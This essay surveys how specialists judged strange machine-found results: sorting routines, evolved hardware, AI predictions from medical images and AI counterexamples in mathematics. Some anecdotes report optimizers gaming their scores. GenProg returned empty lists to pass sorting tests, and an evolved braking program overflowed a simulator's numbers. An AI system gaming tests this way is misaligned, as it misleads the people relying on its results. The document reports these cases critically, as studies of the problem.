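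Most of the 70% gain probably came from removing branches, since saving one instruction out of 18 cannot explain a gain that large. Branches are the points where a processor must predict which way an "if" will go, and it loses time when the prediction is wrong. According to Justine, the library's old code compiled into many branches. Human programmers already knew how to avoid them, and the 18-instruction human routine had none.

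The gains also depended on the data and the machine. In Mankowitz and colleagues' benchmarks, sorting decimal numbers on an Intel Skylake processor became 2% slower for 16 items and 1.2% slower for 262,144. Justine's sorting function ran at 255 megabytes per second with the short routines and 275 without them. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that one sorting method ran about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 items, but the speedup shrank as the lists grew.

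DeepMind also claimed to have proved, by enumerating roughly 10³² programs, that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, responded with a 14-instruction program that uses a loop. In case DeepMind had meant only programs without branches, he added a branchless 15-instruction program that looks up the right order in a small table.

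Neri's 14-instruction program reads the same memory location more than once, while AlphaDev's rules allowed only one read per location. DeepMind's proof may therefore hold under those rules, but the published claim was broader. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that ran between 6% and 29% faster than AlphaDev's in his benchmarks, although recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions. He disputed the claims that AlphaDev's routine was "shortest" and "fastest", but not that it sorts correctly. His counterexample to "shortest" is conclusive, because anyone can count the instructions and run the program.

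### Massalin's four-instruction program

Programs that look wrong but work existed long before AlphaDev. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that tried every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until it found one that matched a given function. One such function was signum, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A compiler needed nine instructions for it, and according to Massalin, most programmers would need eight and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version for the Motorola 68020 processor.

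They use two registers (small storage slots in the processor) and the carry flag, a bit that records whether the last sum overflowed. The number x starts in one register, and the answer ends up in the other, here called the answer register.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x, which pushes its sign bit into the carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 0 |
| Subtract the answer register from itself, then subtract the carry | answer −1 | answer 0 | answer 0 |
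| Subtract the doubled x and the carry from zero, which sets the carry unless x was 0 | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Double the answer register and add the carry | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A careful reviewer would probably stop at the second line, which does arithmetic on a register that has not been given a value. This is safe because the line subtracts the register from itself, so the starting value cancels out. The program also never compares x with anything, although a comparison is the natural way to check whether a number is positive.

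Massalin tested candidates on a few chosen numbers, such as −1000, 0 and 456, then on every whole number from −1024 to 1024, and finally checked by hand the programs that passed. The tests alone are weaker than AlphaDev's check, since a 32-bit number can take about four billion values. But a program this short can be verified by hand for the remaining values, as the table shows.

Specialists disagreed about whether the superoptimizer was useful. Henry Baker called it "one of the neatest hacks of all time" in *Massalin's Superoptimizer paper* (1994), a message to a discussion group on compilers. Three years later, in the same group, Randy Hyde wrote that he slapped people on the wrists whenever they mentioned it. He objected that the shortest program is not always the fastest, and that the search took far too long, claiming it needed 40 hours to find three instructions. That figure looks too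 harsh, since Massalin had reported finding programs of 12 instructions in several hours, but Hyde was right that the method does not scale. A later version from GNU, a free-software project, could usually find programs of about five instructions, and its longest, of seven, took several weeks. Neri's 18-instruction program, which ran faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction one, later supported Hyde's point that the shortest program is not always the fastest.

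Researchers have sometimes assumed that a correct program passed its tests only because of a bug. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate solutions and make altered copies of the best. In one, Babak Hodjat applied such an algorithm to the multiplexer problem, in which a program must forward the right input signal. The algorithm produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team assumed that a bug in the scoring had let it through and tested it on every possible case to expose the bug, but the solution was right every time. It could work with so few rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

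In another anecdote, the same kind of suspicion was correct. Researchers gave GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs other programs, a faulty sorting routine and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired version always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. (Tests can also reject correct code.) AlphaDev could not have passed this way, because DeepMind compared its output with the expected answer.

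### Matrix multiplication and the question of who was first

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) in the usual way takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64, and the savings compound for larger matrices.

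In October 2022 DeepMind published results from AlphaTensor, another program that learned by playing a one-player game. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. In the same arithmetic it reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a scheme with 95.

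In May 2025, AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, produced a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting for 56 years. Readers soon pointed out older methods that do as well or better. One that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also needs 48, and one that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46. Both assume that *a* times *b* equals *b* times *a*, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of blocks of numbers, so neither method can be applied to its own blocks as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's scheme can, so DeepMind's claim is correct only among methods that can be applied this way. Other mathematicians soon found a version with 48 multiplications that does not need complex numbers.

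The specialists doubted the priority and scope of these results, not their correctness, and a literature search was the appropriate way to test those doubts. Anyone can check whether such a scheme is correct by expanding the products and collecting the terms.

### Antennas, chips and detectors

Engineers can test a physical design by building and measuring it. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center did this with antennas for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites that NASA launched in March 2006. The antennas look like badly bent paperclips, and their shapes came from an evolutionary algorithm that scored each candidate in a radio simulator. The team built and measured prototypes, and reported that a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional helical antennas that a contractor had designed for the mission. The evolved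 antennas flew on the satellites, but the efficiency figures come from the team that designed them.

Recorded reactions to evolved hardware at the time were mostly puzzlement. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) described engineers puzzled by novel designs and noted that designers who use evolution must trust the whole process, whereas traditional engineers take comfort in rigid specifications. At least some evolved designs were probably sound, since Jason Lohn of the Ames group told Salon that a number of algorithms had come up with designs that other inventors had already patented.

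In the 1990s, Peter Bentley wanted to evolve useful objects on a computer. According to Lehman and colleagues, professional designers told him this was impossible because computers cannot invent new designs, and that evolution could not even come up with a table. His system evolved several working tables. He had one built, and it has stayed in use for nearly two decades. The designers were wrong, but they had rejected the idea before there was any particular table to judge. Bentley himself told the story, long afterwards, for a collection that favoured surprises.

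Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton published a method for designing wireless chips in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. These chips contain small metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers normally start from a familiar template, such as a coil or a line, and adjust its dimensions. Sengupta's group instead trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of tiny metal squares would affect a signal, then searched for patterns that behaved as they wanted. The search took minutes instead of days or weeks, and the resulting designs look like random blotches.

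Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand these structures, though they can work better than conventional ones. His group had chips made and measured them, so the evidence does not come only from simulation. Engineers who have to repair or adapt a chip still have good reason to object to a design they cannot understand, even when it performs well. Sengupta has also warned that the method can produce faulty arrangements that human designers must correct.

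The gravitational-wave detector designs that Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published in *Physical Review X* in 2025 have no such support yet. Gravitational waves are tiny stretches of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. Today's detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms and compare them when they return. The researchers let an optimiser arrange mirrors, lasers and other components freely and scored the results in a simulator. Dozens of the designs scored better than the best existing plans for a next-generation detector. For some kinds of event, they could observe a volume of the universe up to 50 times larger.

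Adhikari, who has spent his career on gravitational-wave detectors, told *Quanta Magazine* that the AI's first designs were an incomprehensible mess with no sense of symmetry. He said he would have called such a design ridiculous if one of his students had brought it to him. This is the closest any of these experts comes to admitting a false rejection, but the rejection was hypothetical. He and his colleagues spent months simplifying the designs and working out why they performed well. One design sent light through an extra kilometres-long ring before it reached the detector. The team traced the benefit to ideas about reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier.

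Finding a known physical principle in a strange design makes it less likely that the optimiser exploited an error in the simulator. But nobody has built any of these detectors, which would be very expensive at full size, so it is too early to say that anyone who calls them ridiculous is wrong.

### Thompson's circuit and the cells that did nothing

An optimiser can also produce a design that works for reasons nobody would want to rely on. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire with software. He tested every candidate on a real chip, so none could succeed by exploiting flaws in a simulator. The circuit had to tell a high tone from a low one without the clock that digital circuits normally use to keep time. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, using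 a small corner of the chip.

Some of the cells had no connected path to the output, so by ordinary circuit logic they could do nothing. Thompson disabled them, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to some subtle electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

An engineer who called those cells useless would have been wrong, as a bench measurement would have shown, but would have been right to refuse to use the circuit. It worked only at about the temperature of Thompson's laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that one chip, so a company could not have copied it onto a thousand others and expected them all to work. Thompson had scored circuits only on whether they could tell two tones apart on one chip in one room.

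Paul Layzell and Jon Bird had a similar surprise in 2002, when they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal. Some of the circuits were instead amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and would have produced no signal without them.

### Why distrust of simulated designs is partly sound

Simulators are simplified models, and an optimiser searches for whatever scores well in them, including solutions that score well only because the model is wrong. Human designers seldom find these errors because they know how aircraft or atoms behave and don't try absurd solutions. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't rule out such solutions unless somebody builds that knowledge into the score.

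In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums that hold the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious, found nothing wrong with the algorithm, and turned to the simulator. The winning programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Lehman and colleagues wrote that in reality this was an exceedingly poor solution.

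William Punch's work with a group of physicists went wrong in a similar way. The physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, because the model gave that arrangement a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this and ran the search again. It then found arrangements that had very low energies but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

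In both cases the specialists could say why they rejected the answer. Feldt's solutions were too good and came too quickly, and Punch's broke known laws. Adhikari's designs were also very good and very strange, but he and his colleagues could check them for a simulator error and found a recognisable mechanism instead.

An expert's rejection of a machine's answer is harder to judge when nobody can test the answer. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The resulting maps scored very highly on a standard measure in geology. An expert declared that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could consider them a solution, because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. He was almost certainly right, since many different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes and his knowledge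 of how layers form rules most of them out. Lehman and colleagues note that scores in general often omit what experts know but never thought to write down. Still, the anecdote rests on the expert's opinion, with no mention of drilling to find out what was underground.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the behaviour of real robots. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and its task was to reach a lamp. Roboticists' standard wiring for such a robot steers it smoothly toward the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in eccentric circles that drifted toward the lamp, which looks like a waste of energy. The spinning kept working at higher speeds where the standard wiring failed. It was also less affected by small differences between robots and less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

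## Did doctors reject predictions from medical images that proved real?

Researchers have trained neural networks to predict things from medical images that doctors cannot see in them, such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Doctors mostly reacted with surprise. Some papers describe a general belief among specialists that a task was impossible, but the usual accounts name no doctor who called a particular prediction wrong and later had to take it back. Doctors also had good reason to be cautious, because other predictions that looked just as impressive turned out to rest on traces of the scanner or the hospital in the images.

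### Sex and age from photographs of the retina

Eye doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested it on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from a US-based service that screens for diabetic eye disease.

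In both groups the network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In the British group, the network's age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone. It predicted smoking much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.71.

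The network's forecast of heart attacks and similar events within five years had an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. The patient's age alone had an AUC of 0.66, so a network that can read age from the photograph could predict almost as well without finding any sign of heart disease. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) investigated the same problem in 3,000 Qataris in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*.

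Ophthalmologists reasonably wanted to see the result repeated. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote that the finding had captivated many in the field but that nobody had replicated it yet. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) replicated it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Clinicians who wrote no code trained a network on photographs of 84,743 UK Biobank participants. Its AUC was 0.93 on later photographs from the same study. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it was right 78.6% of the time overall, 85.4% when the centre of the retina was healthy and 69.4% when it was diseased.

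This replication was only partly independent, because Poplin's group had also used UK Biobank. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a mixed population of clinic patients and reported an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina. The signal seems real, but weaker in everyday patients than the original AUC of 0.97 suggested.

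Some of the difference between men's and women's retinas is visible to people who know where to look. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by its research group on young adults, which predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 using measurements that doctors already understood. For example, women's retinas had a more oval optic disc, and one artery ran closer to the centre of vision.

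Korot and colleagues made the strongest statement about what specialists had believed, writing that predicting sex from retinal images was "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas". They wrote this after the original result, and it describes something nobody had thought of trying, so it doesn't show that specialists had rejected the prediction.

### Race from X-rays and scans

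Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that identifying a patient's race from medical images is almost impossible. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. The AUC was at least 0.91 on chest X-rays from hospital systems that had supplied no training images, and 0.87 or 0.90 on outside chest CT scans, depending on the collection. It was 0.81 on mammograms, which the researchers tested only within one hospital system.

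The networks might have been relying on some ordinary difference between groups of patients, such as body weight. To test this, the researchers tried to predict race from each such difference alone.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |
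| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

They also tried to remove the signal. The AUC was still about 0.95 after they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density. Networks trained on one ninth of the image usually did almost as well as those trained on all of it. After one type of filter, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still performed well. Training on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine also made little difference.

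In the same paper, though, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, so patterns of disease may have contributed to the predictions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos across institutions, but predicted race less accurately, and did so poorly at other institutions. It suggests that the networks predicted other traits that differ between racial groups and used those to predict race. Both findings could be true, since an X-ray and an ultrasound video record different things.

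Gichoya and colleagues describe the closest case in medicine to a false rejection, but it does not qualify. Radiologists believed that they could not see race in an X-ray and that the image therefore held no information about it. The second part was wrong, but nothing in the study contradicts the first. The belief was also tacit, so there is no dated statement to check, and the people who reported it were the ones who had overturned it.

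### Atrial fibrillation from a normal heart tracing

In atrial fibrillation the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, which raises the risk of a stroke. Episodes often come and go without symptoms, so an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, may look normal if a nurse makes it between episodes. In 2019 Attia and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify many of these patients from a normal-looking ECG. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that they used the records of more than 180,000 patients and that a single ten-second recording gave an AUC of 0.87. The sensitivity was 79% and the specificity 79.5%. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. (This is a different use of "sensitivity" from *d′*.)

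*A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of Machine Learning* reports that 8.4% of the patients in the test group had verified fibrillation. At that prevalence, only about one in four of the people the network flagged had fibrillation on record. The rest could be false alarms or people with undiagnosed fibrillation.

Noseworthy and colleagues tested this prospectively, running the algorithm first and then having about 1,000 people at risk of stroke wear a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The monitors found fibrillation in 48 of the 633 people whom the algorithm had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 whom it had rated low-risk (1.6%). The trial also compared screening with usual care among high-risk patients, and fibrillation was found in 10.6% of those screened and 3.6% of those receiving usual care. That comparison is harder to interpret, because wearing a monitor for weeks will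 uncover more fibrillation whatever the algorithm predicted. The difference between 7.6% and 1.6% is better evidence that the algorithm had detected something real, even though more than nine in ten of the high-risk group had no episode on the monitor.

Nobody is certain what the network detects. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) attributes the signal to early disease of the heart's upper chambers, which leaves faint marks on the ECG even while the rhythm is normal. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues confirmed the finding in Japanese patients in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG* (2022). Their algorithm did especially well when the data included ECGs made after a patient's first recorded episode, so part of the signal may be an after-effect of the fibrillation or its treatment. In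 that case, the network would be better at finding existing cases than at predicting new ones.

The usual accounts of the ECG finding don't name any cardiologist who had called it impossible. They describe a pattern too subtle for people to notice, and a cardiologist who reads such an ECG as normal is right about the rhythm.

### Breast cancer from a mammogram read as normal

Mirai is a neural network that uses a woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Its developers trained it on images from Massachusetts General Hospital. The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* reports that Yala and colleagues then tested it on mammograms from seven sites and found that it remained accurate.

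According to AuntMinnie's *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer*, researchers tested Mirai on mammograms in which they had replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other. When they replaced the breast that would develop cancer, the AUC for predicting cancer within a year fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. When they replaced the healthy breast, performance did not change. Mirai therefore seems to respond more to something in the affected breast, possibly a very early tumour, than to general traits such as age that would show in both.

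Hall (2026) reports the newest large comparison, from May 2026, in *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification*. The study looked back at 123,091 mammograms from 67,019 women. Doctors often offer extra scans to women with dense breasts, because dense tissue can hide tumours. AJMC (2026) reports that a rule based on density would have sent 41.4% of the exams for extra imaging, and those exams accounted for 46.0% of later cancers. A rule based on Mirai, the deep learning model, would have sent 22.7% of the exams, accounting for 49.1% of later cancers. The density rule did little better than choosing women at random, while the Mirai rule found cancers at about twice the random rate. One of the researchers, Constance Lehman, is also chief executive of Clairity, a company that develops software for predicting breast cancer risk.

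Mirai has no prospective results yet. A trial by the University of California, San Francisco, which began in November 2025, plans to enrol 400 participants. Clinical Trials Finder's *Mirai-MRI* lists it as recruiting. Women whom Mirai rates high-risk after a normal or benign mammogram will have an MRI scan within 12 months, according to the registered design that Veeva reproduces. Decentrialz lists a second trial, by the University of Massachusetts and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 200 participants.

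Research on other programs suggests how much radiologists could be missing. RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish study that ran three commercial systems on old mammograms. At 90% specificity, which means flagging 10% of healthy women, a system flagged up to 19.7% of future patients six years before their diagnosis. A flag that early therefore roughly doubles a woman's odds of a later diagnosis.

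A radiologist who reads such a mammogram as normal has not rejected Mirai's prediction, because the radiologist reports whether a cancer is visible now, while Mirai estimates whether one will appear within five years. Some of the early signs may have been visible to a person. In that case the radiologist missed a tumour, which is a different error from dismissing a correct prediction.

### Pneumonia, beer and refried beans

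Networks can be just as accurate for reasons unrelated to the patient's body. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

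A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because the network could gain points by identifying which hospital an image came from. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, scored 0.861 on the combined test.

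Networks could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, with more than 99.9% accuracy for the two main sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital even without it. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell emergency department images from inpatient ones every time. The researchers learned afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

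Zech and colleagues tested whether the network used these differences by building artificial groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
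| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored on images from other hospitals. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but has no real connection with the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists other medical examples, including networks that took chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so the networks learned to find patients who had already been diagnosed.

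In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues trained networks to make a deliberately absurd prediction from knee X-rays: whether people avoided beer or refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). They used more than 25,000 images, according to Medical Economics (2024), and the networks did much better than they should have. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the accuracy moderate. The researchers traced it to differences such as X-ray equipment and markings from particular clinics. Plausibly, diets vary from place to place, and a network can recognise where an X-ray was taken.

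An orthopaedic surgeon who says that a knee does not show whether the patient drinks beer is right, even though a network's prediction from the X-ray is often correct. The network has learned patterns in the image files that don't come from the knee itself. For the same reason, a high AUC alone could not have shown that a radiologist was wrong to doubt that X-rays reveal race.

### Outside data, confounders and prospective use

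Researchers use three main checks to tell a real signal from a shortcut. The first is external validation, testing the model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. The pneumonia networks failed this test, as did many programs meant to detect COVID-19. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that such programs were accurate on images from familiar sources but poor on images from new ones. The retinal and race findings did much better on this test.

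However, a shortcut can still work at another hospital if both hospitals share the habit it relies on. Zech and colleagues point out that hospitals use portable X-ray machines for sicker patients, so a network could treat any portable image as a likely case of pneumonia. The network might then pass a test at another hospital without giving the doctor any new information.

Another check is to remove or equalise confounders, the other differences between groups that could explain the result. Zech and colleagues did this with their balanced groups. Removing confounders is difficult because researchers must first think of each one. Hill's team succeeded only marginally, and he told Dartmouth Health that when they blocked one pattern, the network would learn another that it had not used before. It could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out many explanations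 for the race result, which makes a shortcut less likely, but there could still be one that nobody thought to test.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, are weaker evidence than they look. Hill's networks also produced them for predictions about refried beans. Poplin and colleagues' maps for predicting sex highlighted the optic disc, but they came from smaller networks than the ones that achieved the published accuracy. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers edit the image and see whether the prediction changes. The mirrored mammograms were a simple version of this test.

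A prospective trial, one kind of outcome evidence, tests whether a prediction helps with new patients in an ordinary clinic. Of the four findings, only the ECG algorithm has a reported prospective trial, and that trial did not assign patients at random.

### What a clinician can conclude from an unexplained prediction

If a network has an AUC of 0.9 and nobody knows why, a clinician can fairly conclude that images like the ones in the test contain information about the answer. But that information may not come from the patient's body, and it may disappear when the clinic replaces its scanner. Successful external validation at varied hospitals makes both problems less likely, so it is reasonable for a clinician to ask for it. Hill said the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine.

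How much explanation a doctor needs also depends on what they would do with the prediction. If the ECG algorithm flags a patient, the doctor can order a heart monitor, which checks for fibrillation and does little harm if the algorithm was wrong. Starting a blood thinner based on the score alone would be much harder to justify, since the drug can cause bleeding and most flagged patients in the trial had no episode on the monitor. An extra MRI after a high Mirai score lies somewhere in between, because it can find a tumour but can also lead to anxiety and needless biopsies.

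The opposite mistake is to conclude that an image doesn't contain information because no expert can see it. The retinal results show that this is a poor argument, and it can also be dangerous. If a network can recognise race in an X-ray, it can also use race as a shortcut when it predicts disease, and a radiologist who believes X-rays contain no information about race will not think to check. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which X-ray programs wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. They recommend that developers test a program's accuracy separately by race, sex and age, which a hospital can do without knowing how the network recognises these traits.

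## How have mathematicians judged AI proofs and counterexamples?

In 2026 AI systems answered several questions that had been open for decades, and more than once the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. Specialists were much better at judging the AI systems' arguments than at predicting the answers. The published accounts name nobody who called a correct argument wrong, and the usual complaint was that an argument was unreadable or explained too little.

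### FunSearch's cap set

Mathematicians had little reason to dispute the early results. In December 2023 DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model wrote short programs and another program scored their output. The language model then received the best programs as examples to improve on. One task was the cap set problem for lists of eight digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to collect as many lists as possible without including any three that form a line, meaning that in every position their digits are all the same or all different.

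FunSearch found a collection of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Any two lists determine the third on their line, so a computer can check all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is never in the collection. The result did not contradict any conjecture. Mathematicians could also read the short program that built the collection.

### The unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős found more pairs with a square grid, where some distances occur in many directions. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid makes that distance one unit. If the distance is chosen to suit the size of the grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than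 *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, he expected the number of pairs to eventually stay below *n* to that power.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians (2026) explain the proof, give their reactions, and describe the conjecture as the common belief among experts. The model kept Erdős's basic idea but replaced the whole numbers with number fields, larger number systems that include the roots of certain polynomials. It used an infinite sequence of these fields, each more complicated than the last.

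OpenAI asked one of the nine, Daniel Litt, to check the proof, and he soon concluded that it was correct. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, if a human had submitted it, though he said he lacked the background for a detailed assessment. The group then cut the argument down to a few pages. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought a longer argument might have been harder to check because people would have been less willing to put in the time.

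A computer has since checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two separate Lean versions, one of 14,831 lines and another of about 33,000. Both assume two older theorems about number fields. The disproof stands, but the true growth rate is still unknown. Will Sawin has raised the lower limit on the exponent to 1.014114, and the best upper limit is still 4/3 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*).

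### Why nobody had found the counterexample

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks people probably spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture because Erdős always said it was true. Gowers gives better, firsthand evidence. He had worked on the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The model, by contrast, spent a significant majority of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar.

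But belief was only part of the explanation. Erdős offered 500 dollars for either a proof or a disproof. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and failed. He had considered using a sequence of increasingly complicated fields, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail, so he worked with simpler ones.

Sawin explains why even a determined search could have stalled. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. Every field gives the same bound Erdős had, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the region of points the same size and let the fields grow.

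Most of the people who knew the right number theory were also not interested in the problem. Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of it. She believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that nobody had any reason to assemble such a group. This can't be tested now, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

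### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. In three dimensions, such a map turns the coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* into three new ones. Its Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes there. Where the determinant is not zero, points close to each other stay distinct. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first one, so no two points can land on the same spot.

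On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that an AI model had found. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives its three formulas, which are shorter with *u* standing for 1 + *xy*:

$$f_1 = u^3 z + u\,y^2(1+3u)$$

$$f_2 = y + 3x\,[\,u^2 z + y^2(1+3u)\,]$$

$$f_3 = x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2 z)$$

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet three different points all land on (−1/4, 0, 0).

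| Point (*x*, *y*, *z*) | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

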